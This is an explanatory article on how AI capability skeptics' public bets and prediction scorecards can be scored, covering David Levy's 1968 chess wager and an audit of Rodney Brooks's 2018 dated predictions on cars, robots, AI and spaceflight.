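# Public bets and self-graded prediction scorecards by AI capability skeptics

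## What makes a prediction checkable, and how bets and scorecards are scored

A capability skeptic doubts that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, or will soon do, what their promoters say. Such a skeptic may or may not think AI is dangerous, and many people who fear AI expect it to become very capable very soon. Most skeptics make their case in essays and interviews, which are hard to grade afterwards, but a few have published dated predictions or bet money. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a public scorecard of his own predictions since 2018. In December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027.

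*The AI Skeptics* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, sorts skeptics into three camps. Some, like the writer Ed Zitron, regard AI as a con by the technology industry. Marcus and others think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot reach general intelligence without new ideas. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton grants that the technology is powerful but expects institutions to adopt it slowly. These differences matter for betting because different evidence would count against each camp. A striking new ability would count against Marcus's view, but Narayanan could accept it and ask how many firms use it.

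Critics often accuse skeptics of shifting the goalposts, which means changing the standard for success when someone has met the old one or is about to. The complaint has some historical basis. People once took chess, speech recognition and the reading of images as signs of intelligence, and many reclassified them as routine computation once machines could do them. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this as a recurring feature of AI research, and Brooks himself remarked in 2002 that people tend to regard a system as "just computation" once they understand it. The technology journalist Casey Newton has made a related complaint, that one group of skeptics focuses so much on AI's current limits that it misses the advances. *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, a reply on Marcus's newsletter, describes and rejects that charge.

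Skeptics make the same accusation in return. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) argue that the people announcing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the breadth of a human mind) have redefined it. They say some now equate AGI with doing a large share of economically useful work, and others with high scores on benchmarks, standardized tests researchers use to compare AI systems. In a summary quoted by New Savanna (2026), Capraro says the definition used to rest on robustness, generalization and reliability.

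Disputes of this kind are nearly impossible to settle in retrospect because neither side wrote down a standard at the start. Some new objections are fair. Nobody has an exact account of flexible human intelligence, so someone who keeps finding things that models cannot do may be working out what the word "intelligence" required all along. To an outside observer, that person looks the same as someone who changes the standard to avoid conceding. The proposed remedy is precommitment, which means stating in public, before anyone knows the outcome, what result by what date would count against one's view.

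### The parts of a checkable commitment

A precommitment is only as good as its resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding whether a prediction came true or who won a bet. Suppose Anna, a translator, says that machines cannot translate literature, and Ben, a programmer, disagrees. Their disagreement is too vague to settle, so they agree on a specific bet. Anna bets that by 31 December 2030 no AI system will translate a Hungarian novel into English so well that two of three named editors, reading blind, rate the result at least as highly as a professional's translation. Anna pays Ben £200 if a system does this by the deadline, and Ben pays Anna £200 otherwise. A named fourth editor rules on anything the wording leaves open.

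| Part | In Anna and Ben's bet | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An AI system translates a Hungarian novel into English | Ben produces a sonnet, and Anna replies that she meant novels |
| Threshold | Two of three editors rate it at least as highly as a professional's version | Ben calls the result good, and Anna points to a clumsy pun on page 40 |
| Deadline | 31 December 2030 | Ben answers every failure with "not yet", so Anna can never win |
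| Judge | Three named editors, reading blind | Anna and Ben each grade the translation, and each wins |
| Stake | £200 a side | Anna can make the claim for effect, at no cost if she is wrong |
| Rule for disputes | A fourth editor decides | The "professional" turns out to have used AI, and the bet stalls |

Few real commitments have all six. A fixed-test bet leaves the threshold and most of the judging to a named exam, benchmark or set of prompts. A self-graded scorecard is a list of predictions whose author also decides which came true. It has claims and deadlines but no independent judge, and the author stakes only a reputation. A precise bet can also miss the broader question it was meant to test. A program might satisfy Anna's three editors with one novel and fail with the next fifty. Ben would then win the bet, even though Anna would still be mostly right about machines and literature.

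### What accepting a bet reveals

Suppose a skeptic bets against some event. She loses an amount *L* if it happens and gains *G* if it does not. If she gives the event probability *p*, her expected gain is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

which is the same as *G* − *p* × (*G* + *L*). That is positive, and she should accept, when

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the probability of the event at which the bet has zero expected gain for either side. If each side stakes £200, it is 200/400, or 50%. If a skeptic risks £1,000 to win £100, it is 100/1,100, or about 9%.

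When someone bets against an event, the odds she accepts set an upper limit on the probability she gives it and a lower limit on the probability her opponent gives it. Her estimate could be anywhere below that upper limit. If she takes an even-money bet, for example, she may give the event a 45% chance or no chance at all. Narrowing the range requires offering her different odds. If she will risk £1,000 to win £100 but refuses to risk £5,000 for the same prize, her probability lies somewhere between about 2% and 9%.

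All this assumes that only money is at stake. Public bets also bring attention, whoever wins. If that attention is worth *B* to her, she should accept when *p* < (*G* + *B*) / (*G* + *L*). At £100 a side, attention worth £40 raises the threshold from 50% to 70%, so she may rationally take a bet she expects to lose. At £10,000 a side, the same £40 raises it only to 50.2%. This is the main reason to give less weight to small bets between well-known people.

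Long deadlines weaken the signal in other ways. At a discount rate of 7% a year, £100 payable in ten years is worth about £51 today, so a stake that looks large may matter little to the bettor. The timing of payments can also change the effective odds. Suppose a skeptic is offered an even £100 bet over ten years in which she pays as soon as the event occurs but collects only at the end, and she expects the event, if it happens, to happen after one year. In today's money she is risking about £93 to win £51, so her break-even probability falls from 50% to 35%. She could think the event unlikely, at 40%, and still be right to refuse. A refusal is even weaker evidence of what someone believes than an acceptance, since people also decline bets because they dislike gambling or doubt that the other side will pay.

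### Scoring a list of predictions

A single bet gives only one result, which may be due to luck. A list of predictions provides more evidence, but counting the correct ones is a poor way to grade it. A skeptic, like almost anyone else, will usually get four or five right by predicting that five spectacular promises won't come true.

The Brier score is a better measure for predictions that carry probabilities. It is the average, across all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The score means little without a baseline, which is the score that a simple or consensus forecast would have received on the same questions. In the invented example below, the simple forecaster knows only that about one in five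 such promises comes true on time.

| Event | Happened? | Skeptic | Simple forecast | Consensus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| B | No | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| C | No | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| D | Yes | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| E | No | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Brier score | | 0.112 | 0.160 | 0.036 |

The skeptic's squares are 0.01, 0.04, 0.01, 0.49 and 0.01, which sum to 0.56 and average 0.112. That beats the simple forecast, so the skeptic knew something. But it is about three times as bad as the consensus score, and 0.49 of the 0.56 total comes from event D, the only event that happened. A hit count that treats anything under 50% as a "no" gives the skeptic four out of five, which looks impressive.

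Many scorecards give only dates or yes-or-no answers. A grader who wants a Brier score must then supply the probabilities, and the score depends on which ones the grader chooses. If the grader treats the skeptic's five answers as 0% forecasts, the score is 0.200, which is worse than the simple forecast's score.

### David Levy's chess wager, 1968 to 1989

Computer chess provides a complete example, with a skeptic, a deadline, real money and a long aftermath. *ComputerChess History* (Marsland and Schaeffer, 1990) recalls a 1958 prediction that machines would defeat all humans at chess within ten years. When the ten years ended, the best programs were still weak. In August 1968 David Levy, the reigning Scottish champion, attended an AI conference in Edinburgh and at a party beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and leading figure in AI, in a friendly game. McCarthy answered that a program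 would be able to beat Levy within ten years. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. McCarthy took half of the bet, and the host, the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie, took the other half.

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that he was then earning £895 a year as a programming assistant at Glasgow University, so the stake was more than half his annual pay. He had recently beaten one of the existing programs without much trouble and thought McCarthy did not realize how hard chess is. They shook hands and wrote nothing down. Levy would win the bet if no program had defeated him by the end of August 1978.

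Seymour Papert of MIT also joined the bet, and was so confident that he proposed a five-year deadline. Levy said that would be unfair to Papert and accepted a £250 bet from him on the ten-year terms. Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, bet another £250, and around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500. With McCarthy's £250, the bets against Levy totaled £1,250.

At even money the break-even probability was 50%, so by accepting, Levy showed only that he thought his chance of losing was lower. His real belief was much stronger, but the bet didn't test it. In 1973 he wrote that he was tempted to speculate that no program would gain the title of International Master, which he held, before the turn of the century. He added that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes the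 passage.

The deciding match took place in Toronto against Chess 4.7, a Northwestern University program running on a large computer in Minnesota. Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* dates the first game to 26 August. Levy (1978) wrote in the *Spectator* that he underestimated a piece sacrifice in that game and escaped with a draw only because the program failed to win an ending in which it was three pawns up. He won the second and third games by playing carefully, attempting nothing active, and waiting for the program to damage its own position. A tied match would have been enough to win the bet, so he needed only half a point from the last three games. In the fourth, he challenged the program at what it did best, calculating forced sequences of moves, and lost. He returned to his waiting strategy and won the fifth, which made the score 3½–1½. The sixth game was not played.

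Judged by the six parts, the wager was rather loose. Levy remembers McCarthy saying at the party that a program "can beat you", and a program did beat him in game four, but everyone involved evidently understood the threshold to be a match. The deadline also slipped. In a letter of February 1979, reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, Levy wrote that he played the match in August and September, past the date of the handshake. Nobody seems to have objected to either point, but payment was a problem. Levy reported in the same letter that Michie, McCarthy and Papert had paid promptly, while Kozdrowicki had not paid despite telephone calls and letters. Levy could do nothing except name him in print. He had risked £1,250 to collect £1,000, and if he had foreseen this in 1968, his break-even probability would have been 44%.

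McCarthy, the optimist in the bet, sent a friendly letter with his cheque. He wrote that he did not mind losing because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and the real progress had come from "brute force" programs that search enormous numbers of positions without much understanding. This slightly revised what the contest had been about, but McCarthy did not use it to avoid paying.

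In 1979 Levy made a second bet, $1,000 over five years, with the computer scientist Dan McCracken. He won that too, in 1984, by beating the reigning computer champion, Cray Blitz. He remembers the score as 4–0, possibly with one forfeit. He also set up a standing challenge with *Omni* magazine, which offered $1,000 of his own money and $4,000 of the magazine's to the first team whose program beat him in a match. Unlike the bet, the challenge had no deadline, so a program could prove Levy beatable at any time, but there was no date on which he would be proved right.

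Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, won the prize by beating Levy in all four games in London on 12 and 13 December 1989. Levy had not competed seriously for more than ten years and had himself predicted a 0–4 loss. But Peter Jansen, who operated the machine, recalled that the bookmakers' odds had strongly favoured the "Man", in a note quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989*.

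McCarthy said ten years, and it took twenty-one. Levy was right about the first decade and the five years after it, but his wider guess of 1973 was badly wrong, because Deep Thought was playing above International Master level a decade before the turn of the century, whether or not a chess federation would have granted it the formal title. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel of experts in 1984 still could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Levy's £1,000 win was no evidence against any of this, because a ten-year bet settles only what happens in those ten years. It also pays the same whether the skeptic wins easily or, as in Toronto, scores 70% against a program that was improving every year.

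Levy lost a smaller argument, about chess endgames, much faster. In 1974 he bet a group of programmers $100 that they could not make a computer play one type of rook ending correctly within a year. They paid the next year, admitting that they had not even been able to start. In 1977, being "rather greedy" in his words, he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov of the Soviet team behind the program Kaissa. The stakes were a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, with the endgame expert Yuri Averbakh as arbiter. Levy lost about a year later and owed Arlazarov the Scotch.

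He did not treat winning the main bet as proof of his broader claim. In his *Spectator* column that November, he wrote that the match had been far harder than he had dreamed possible in 1968 and that a program might be world champion "within a decade or two". In a 1979 interview with *Omni*, he said he would once have answered "Nonsense" to the idea of a computer champion but was now sure there would be one. Around 1986 he plotted the ratings that programs had achieved against human players each year and drew a straight line through them. The line reached the world champion's rating in 1997. He still expected Kasparov to win that year because, as he told the museum's interviewer, he had spent so long listening to people predict faster progress than actually occurred.

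## Rodney Brooks's 2018 table of dated predictions and its results

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published three tables of predictions, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He had worked in AI since 1976, directed MIT's AI laboratory, and founded companies that sold cleaning robots to households and two-armed robots to factories. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) promised to review the list every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. He complained that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics could make wild predictions about AI without being held responsible for their accuracy, and he wanted readers to be able to hold him to his own.

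Brooks chose his dates with a rough rule. He considers a technology a long way off if nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, even if physics allows it, or if only prototypes exist. If people already use versions of it at scale and the remaining work is incremental, it may arrive fairly soon, provided people want it. By this rule, electric cars and reusable rockets looked easy to him, while flying cars and the hyperloop (a proposal to send passenger capsules through tubes at hundreds of miles per hour) looked hard.

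He also expected adoption to be slow even after the technical problems were solved. His example was IPv6, an internet addressing system that engineers had defined by 1996. He wrote that his own methods would have predicted universal use by about 2010. At the end of 2017, IPv6's share of internet traffic ranged from under 2% to just over 20%, depending on the kind of traffic. In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks makes a similar point about research, where he thinks new ideas need ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.

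### What the labels commit him to

Nearly every date in the tables carries one of three labels. NET ("no earlier than") 2027 means that the event will not happen before 2027. BY 2027 means that it will happen by the end of that year. NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050, so it works like NET 2050. If *T* is the year in which the event happens, then

NET *y* is right when *T* ≥ *y*, and

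BY *y* is right when *T* ≤ *y*.

A NET prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, and a BY prediction only if it hasn't happened by then. Brooks gave NET 2027 for electric cars reaching 30% of US car sales. He would have been wrong if they had reached 30% in 2025, but he is right if they get there in 2060 or never. David Levy's chess wager had the same form as a NET prediction, since he never had to say when a program would beat him. A few of Brooks's rows give both a NET and a BY date, so the event must fall between them for the prediction to be right.

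Each January Brooks colors the dates he thinks he can decide. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) uses green for accurate, red for too pessimistic and blue for too optimistic. A paler blue marks NET ("no earlier than") dates that were correct but whose events had still not happened years later. Brooks first used it in January 2022, for a freeway lane open only to driverless cars, which he had labeled NET 2021. He has since added a category for results he finds ambiguous.

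### The tally

The 43 rows contain 53 dates, because some rows have separate dates for different milestones, such as a laboratory demonstration and a product. There are 36 NET dates, ten BY dates, six NIMLs and one bare year, 2025, which reads like a BY date. The tally below counts each date once and follows Brooks's written verdicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), a July update in which he decided seven more dates ahead of time. A NET date counts as accurate if the event did not happen before the stated year, even where Brooks later decided he had been too hopeful.

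| Field | Dates | NET | BY | NIML | Accurate | Too pessimistic | Too optimistic | Ambiguous | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 19 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Robotics and AI | 20 | 13 | 6 (with the bare year) | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Spaceflight | 14 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 53 | 36 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 19 |

By his own grading, Brooks was right on 29 of 34 decided dates, or 85%. He graded four of the 29 before their dates, which run from 2028 to 2050. One was his hyperloop prediction, which he marked correct 26 years early, when the last company working on a hyperloop closed. Without those four, he was right on 25 of 30.

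Brooks's NET dates have been more accurate than his BY dates. Of the 24 NET dates he has judged so far, 22 were accurate, one was too pessimistic and one is ambiguous. Of the nine BY dates, six were right. One of those six hardly counts. It was BY 2017, for academics starting to talk about the limits of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), and he published it on the first day of 2018 with the comment that it was already happening. Without it, he got five of eight right. Both misses in spaceflight were BY dates. Boeing did not become the second American company to put people into orbit until 2024, and he had predicted 2022. No company will be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by the end of 2026.

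Brooks has been much better at predicting what would not happen soon than at predicting when something would happen. How much credit he deserves for that depends on what other people expected at the time.

### Cars, and what companies were promising

*Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021) reproduces a March 2017 list of other people's forecasts about driverless cars, mostly from industry executives. By January 2026, the deadlines for eighteen of the twenty forecasts Brooks was then tracking had passed, some of them seven years earlier, and according to him none had come true, even late. Jaguar Land Rover had promised fully autonomous cars by 2024. Ford had aimed for 2021, but it and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, in 2022. General Motors gave up on its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024 after spending about $10 billion.

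Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat every one they could find at the end of 2020, and there were none. Brooks rejected the pandemic as an excuse for such forecasts. He wrote that his own predictions were about unexpected events having a bigger effect than other forecasters allow for.

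In 2018, some optimists were already changing what they promised about self-driving cars. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, Brooks discusses an interview in The Verge in which Andrew Ng, a prominent AI entrepreneur, suggested asking people to be "lawful and considerate" around the cars. Brooks took this to mean abandoning the original promise that the cars would fit into the roads as they are.

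His NET dates were fairly bold against this background, and most have held without much argument. He gave 2021 for a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars, and 2024 for one in which the cars would communicate and drive close together at high speed. Nobody has built either. He gave 2023 for driverless package delivery in restricted parts of a major city and for a profitable garage in which cars park themselves. Neither had happened when that year began, and Amazon had just closed its autonomous package-delivery project.

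Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo, the Google sister company that leads the American market, served three cities at the start of 2025 and five at the end, and it promised five more for 2026. In July 2026, eighteen months early, Brooks graded his prediction as correct, reasoning that Waymo would otherwise have to expand from ten cities to fifty in a single year. His grade therefore depends on a forecast, though a safe one.

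Eight of the nine accurate car dates are not independent successes, because they all depend on the fact that driverless cars spread slowly and cities did not rebuild around them. If the technology had taken off in 2020, most of the eight would have failed together. They are stronger evidence than one correct prediction, since Brooks also had to judge how far each application would get, but much weaker than eight independent ones.

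A correct NET date also doesn't show whether the technology will eventually succeed. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), a column about that year's scorecard, described skeptics as "ultimately validated" after authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. Those robotaxis were Cruise's. Waymo gave about four million rides in 2024, and its San Francisco service accounts for the tally's one ambiguous entry, Brooks's prediction of NET 2032 for a taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points.

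The ninth accurate car date, for electric cars, is the best test in the table because it has a numerical threshold, can be checked against published sales figures, and had a real chance of failing. People on social media told Brooks in 2018 that NET 2027 was far too pessimistic, and for a while sales seemed to support them. Battery-electric cars made up about 6% of US sales in the third quarter of 2022, when unit sales were growing by 68% a year. Brooks calculated the following January that the share would reach 28% in 2025 if that growth continued. Even at 50% a year, it would reach 30% in 2026, which would have proved him wrong.

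Growth slowed instead. The share was 8.9% in the third quarter of 2024. It reached a record 10.5% a year later, as buyers hurried to use a federal tax credit before it expired, but was under 8.5% for 2025 as a whole. In July 2026, with manufacturers cutting production, Brooks expected that year's share to fall short of 30% by a factor of nearly three or more. His prediction was right by a wide margin, although he had put the technology in the easy group.

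### Robots in homes and on doorsteps

Brooks's predictions about robots mostly concern things a child can do. He predicted that a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its clutter, narrow gaps and steps, would appear no earlier than 2026 as a laboratory demonstration, 2030 as an expensive product and 2035 as an affordable one. On 1 January 2026 he reported that no robot suitable for a home had coped with both a cluttered house and even a single step. He wrote that Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum cleaner navigate impressively but cannot handle steps. In July he still knew of no demonstration.

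Brooks predicted that a robot able to help an elderly person with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, would arrive no earlier than 2028. He expected robots for single tasks to come first. In July 2026 he knew of none that could do even one of these tasks repeatedly without failing, and he marked the date as correct. He took no pleasure in being right. In 2018 he had assumed that governments and other funders would see the coming shortage of care workers and pay for the basic research, but they did not.

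Brooks predicted that a package delivery robot would be demonstrated no earlier than 2025 and be in general use no earlier than 2028. The robot had to carry a package from a vehicle into a house and put it down inside the front door. According to Brooks, nobody has produced a plausible demonstration. The small robots that deliver restaurant meals in some cities need one person to load them, another to unload them, and a remote operator for emergencies. In 2019 a large American carmaker and a robot company released a video of a humanoid robot climbing out of a van and carrying a package up three steps to a porch. Brooks thinks robots are not much closer to doing even that in reality.

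Brooks's predictions for dexterous robot hands, NET 2030 and BY 2040, are still unresolved. He wrote in 2018 that the hands in use had not improved in forty years. He has since noted that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles. Hands with jointed fingers have improved very slowly, and he says machine learning has not sped up their progress.

These results support Brooks's view that impressive videos are a poor guide to whether a machine is useful. However, Brooks himself decides what counts as a demonstration, and his current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots to customers who might otherwise wait for humanoids. A surprise in the year that remains could also overturn the two NET 2028 verdicts.

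### Was he "a little too optimistic"?

In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well but that overall he had been "a little too optimistic". He found this ironic because many readers had considered him very pessimistic in 2018.

The strict tally gives this some support. Three of the decided dates were too optimistic and one was too pessimistic. The difference is larger than it looks, because only nine of his dates could be proved wrong by a delay, and three of them were. Another 25 could be proved wrong only by early success; one was, and another is ambiguous.

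His comments go further than the tally, because he often treats a NET date as the date he expected the event. He called himself "way too optimistic" about electric cars, although slow sales made his prediction correct. In July 2026 he wrote that his dates of 2030 and 2035 for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one, but a delay cannot make a NET prediction wrong. He evidently expected in 2018 that such robots would be on sale around those years, though his predictions did not commit him to that.

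Brooks can also be scored on this looser reading. Sixteen of his accurate NET dates are for 2026 or earlier. Four of those events have since happened, two of them in spaceflight. Whether two more have happened depends on how one defines a driverless taxi and a conversational agent. For the other ten, his comments record nothing that he would accept as the event happening. He was considerably too optimistic if the dates were his real expectations, but if they were only lower limits, he was almost always right and the table does not show whether he was optimistic.

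Only five of the 43 rows contain both an earliest and a latest year. If Brooks had also given the year by which he thought each event had a 50% chance of happening, readers could have checked whether events tended to come before or after his middle estimate. He gets credit for caution because of his NET dates, but he also concludes from them that even a cautious forecaster expects too much. Both may be true, but the second claim relies on his memory of what he had in mind.

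### What the table says about software

Of the 20 dates in the table titled "Robotics, AI, and Machine Learning", ten are about robots and seven are about opinion, such as when the press would write about the limits of deep learning, when investors would want more than a fashionable technique, and when people would stop treating the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for human in a typed conversation) as a measure of progress. Only the other three, out of 53 dates in all, concern what software can do without a body, so less of the record is about AI in general than the table's title suggests.

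Six of Brooks's seven predictions about opinion had accurate dates. The exception, his only red mark, was that venture capitalists would not see through "X + Deep Learning" before 2021. He later admitted that he wrote this out of frustration and that many of them had understood sooner. None of the seven predictions measures what machines can do, and it is hard to say exactly when an opinion has become widespread.

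One of the three software dates, NET 2030 for an AI system with a continuous existence at the level of a mouse, is still open. The other two are for a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and does not easily fall into recognizable patterns. Brooks gave NET 2023 for a demonstration and 2025 for general use. In January 2024 he considered the problem half solved, since ChatGPT could now talk aloud and did not repeat itself in obvious ways, but it remembered nothing beyond the recent text of a conversation. Two years later he still thought that memory was missing, and he marked himself as too optimistic on the only new software ability for which he had given an arrival year.

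### What he foresaw about language models

In his best-known successful AI prediction, Brooks wrote that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. Large language models became that thing during 2023, after the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had introduced the network design behind them in June 2017. Brooks asked himself whether he had seen language models coming and answered "No and yes". He got the timing right, but admitted that he was lucky with the exact year and said that he had no idea what the technology would be.

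That is a fair summary, though the "yes" is less impressive than it looks. Five years is a wide window in a field where fashions change often, and almost any technology that becomes important within ten years will already have some published research behind it. It is also debatable whether language models, which are deep neural networks, are "beyond deep learning".

Brooks kept writing about language models as they improved. In January 2021 he listed GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, among the year's "overhyped stupidities" and wrote that AI had achieved no big milestones in 2020. In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT became famous, he told readers to calm down. His candidate for the next big thing was then "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on explicit symbols, though he doubted it would last. He added that language models "may find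 a niche" and that their novelty would wear off as people struggled to build reliable products with them.

Brooks's tone had changed by January 2025, when he called the models' facility with language amazing and called it a surprise that they worked as well as they did (Brooks 2025). He still thought people overrated them, because a system that picks likely next words will mix sound answers with invented ones, and the user cannot tell in advance which will come out. He denied that AI was about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. In 2026 he praised the rapid evolution of coding assistants over the previous year or so as real progress in a narrow field.

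None of this appears as a red mark, because Brooks put no date on his most important claims about software. In the text around the 2018 tables, he wrote that AI would consist of "point solutions", meaning separate systems for separate tasks, for "a long time", which sets no deadline. One language model can translate, summarize, write programs and answer questions about law. That looks like strong evidence against him, though he could reply that such a model still cannot do most of what a person does.

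In a September 2017 essay, a few months before he published the table, Brooks wrote that no existing program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He used this to argue that AI was a long way from improving itself. The claim was reasonable in 2017, but he didn't include it in the table with a NET date. A dated version would have been a better test of his judgment about software than anything in the table, because writing code is one of the abilities in which AI has since advanced fastest.

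Outside his tables, Brooks's best evidence about AI software concerns radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because programs would outperform them within five years. Brooks pointed out in 2025 that the world needed more radiologists than ever, and that they were using deep learning as a tool. This supports his view that jobs change more slowly than technologists expect. It is weaker evidence about how well programs read scans, since hospitals may have many reasons to keep radiologists.

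Part of the problem is how he picked his questions. Brooks wrote the tables in reply to promises he considered exaggerated, so they cover many things that promoters were predicting and few that nobody expected. In spaceflight, for example, he included rows on SpaceX's promises about Mars and the Moon, which it did not keep, but none on its Falcon 9 rocket. Falcon 9 had launched 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by January 2026, a growth rate of 38% a year that he says he did not foresee. He also avoided at least one likely error in the other direction by leaving a question out. At the end of 2017, with Bitcoin trading above $12,000, he almost added a prediction of when it would fall to $200, but decided that he knew too little about it.

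## Disputed grades and rule changes in Brooks's scorecard

Brooks counts 29 of his 34 dates as accurate, based on his own interpretation of what he wrote. Most entries are hard to read any other way, but a fair outsider could have graded five differently. He has also changed some of the scorecard's rules.

### Driverless taxis with remote helpers

Brooks predicted in 2018 that a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off locations would reach a major US city no earlier than 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He still did not mark himself too pessimistic, because human staff help the cars remotely and the cars do not stop wherever a passenger wants. In July 2026 he left the date out of his count of open predictions, so he evidently regards it as settled, though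 he never gave it a plain verdict.

Waymo does depend on people. Brooks lists agents whom passengers can call, operators who send the cars instructions (to ignore a dead traffic light, for example), and gig workers who shut doors left open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 of the dark signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog formed, and waiting cars blocked intersections. The companies do not advertise how often staff step in. In January 2025 Brooks cited reports of once every one to two miles. He thinks this matters because driverless taxis were supposed to save the cost of a driver, and remote staff add some of that cost back.

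Brooks had put this objection in writing before Waymo succeeded, and four years before he used it to withhold a grade. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) reprints a January 2019 note in which he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". In January 2021 he published questions for reporters to ask the companies, including whether a remote person could set a waypoint to free a stuck car, which is close to what Waymo's staff do.

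Brooks has not always applied it. In January 2023 he described the Cruise cars he had ridden in San Francisco as a "truly driverless taxi service". He took this back a year later, after Cruise admitted that humans intervened a few percent of the time. The retraction was a reasonable response to new facts, but it also means that an expert who had been asking about remote operators for years could not detect them as a passenger.

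The best case against his grade comes from his own table. An earlier row, for the first driverless taxi service of any kind, specified dedicated pick-up and drop-off points, which Brooks compared to bus stops. "Arbitrary" locations in the NET 2032 row therefore most naturally means places that are not dedicated stops. Brooks complains that Waymo sometimes lets him out half a block from his house in the rain, but that is much more like a taxi than a bus. The 2018 row also does not mention remote staff. On this reading he was about eight years too pessimistic, which would be his worst miss in that direction. His point about remote staff is strong enough to make "ambiguous" defensible, but I suspect most independent graders would have marked the entry red.

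In July 2026 Brooks relaxed the same standard for another prediction, that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities will not have driverless taxis before 2028. He now allows services with remote operators, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat, which rules out Tesla. This makes the prediction easier to refute, because Waymo's cities count. Under the literal wording, none of them would count, because the prediction refers back to services whose cars people also drive themselves at other times, and Waymo runs no such service.

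Accepting remote operators in this row did not put Brooks's prediction at risk, since Waymo was heading for ten cities, not fifty. He had already concluded in January 2025 that even the "watered down" version would fall short. He objects to remote operators in the NET 2032 row, where accepting them would leave him with only one defense, the complaint about where the cars stop.

### Whether language models are "beyond deep learning"

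Brooks credits language models with fulfilling his prediction (NET 2023, BY 2027) of a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning". But language models are deep learning, and he had discussed this possibility before the outcome was known.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) reviewed the candidates: transformers (the network design behind language models), foundation models (large models that people adapt to particular uses) and unsupervised learning (learning from unlabeled data). All three seemed to him to derive from deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else turned up, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade on this prediction". Two years later, after transformers and foundation models had turned up in the form of ChatGPT and its rivals, he gave himself a good grade.

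Brooks also wrote in 2018 that there would be many claims to the title before 2023 and that none would pan out. By his own account, people were already excited about transformers in 2021, and that claim did pan out. As late as January 2023, he wrote that people were misjudging ChatGPT as a sign that everything had changed, in a passage reprinted in Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. In its column on the scorecard in which he first gave himself credit, the Los Angeles Times quotes his warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner. He gave no date for this collapse, and it has not happened.

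Brooks could defend himself with his January 2023 argument that ChatGPT contained much more mechanism than a plain deep neural network, and that one might even class it as neuro-symbolic. But he no longer seems to hold that view, since in January 2026 he described language models as built on the same kind of network with many more layers.

The better defense comes from his 2022 post, where he says that neural networks had already been the next big thing three times. By that account, "next big thing" means whatever the field is most excited about, and one kind of neural network can succeed another. Language models plainly became that thing in 2023. But this reduces "beyond deep learning" to little more than "after the last fashion", which is not how he read it in 2022. Anyone who takes the words literally would leave the BY 2027 half of the prediction open for another year, though the NET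 2023 half is correct on either reading.

### Memory, magazine stories and passengers in orbit

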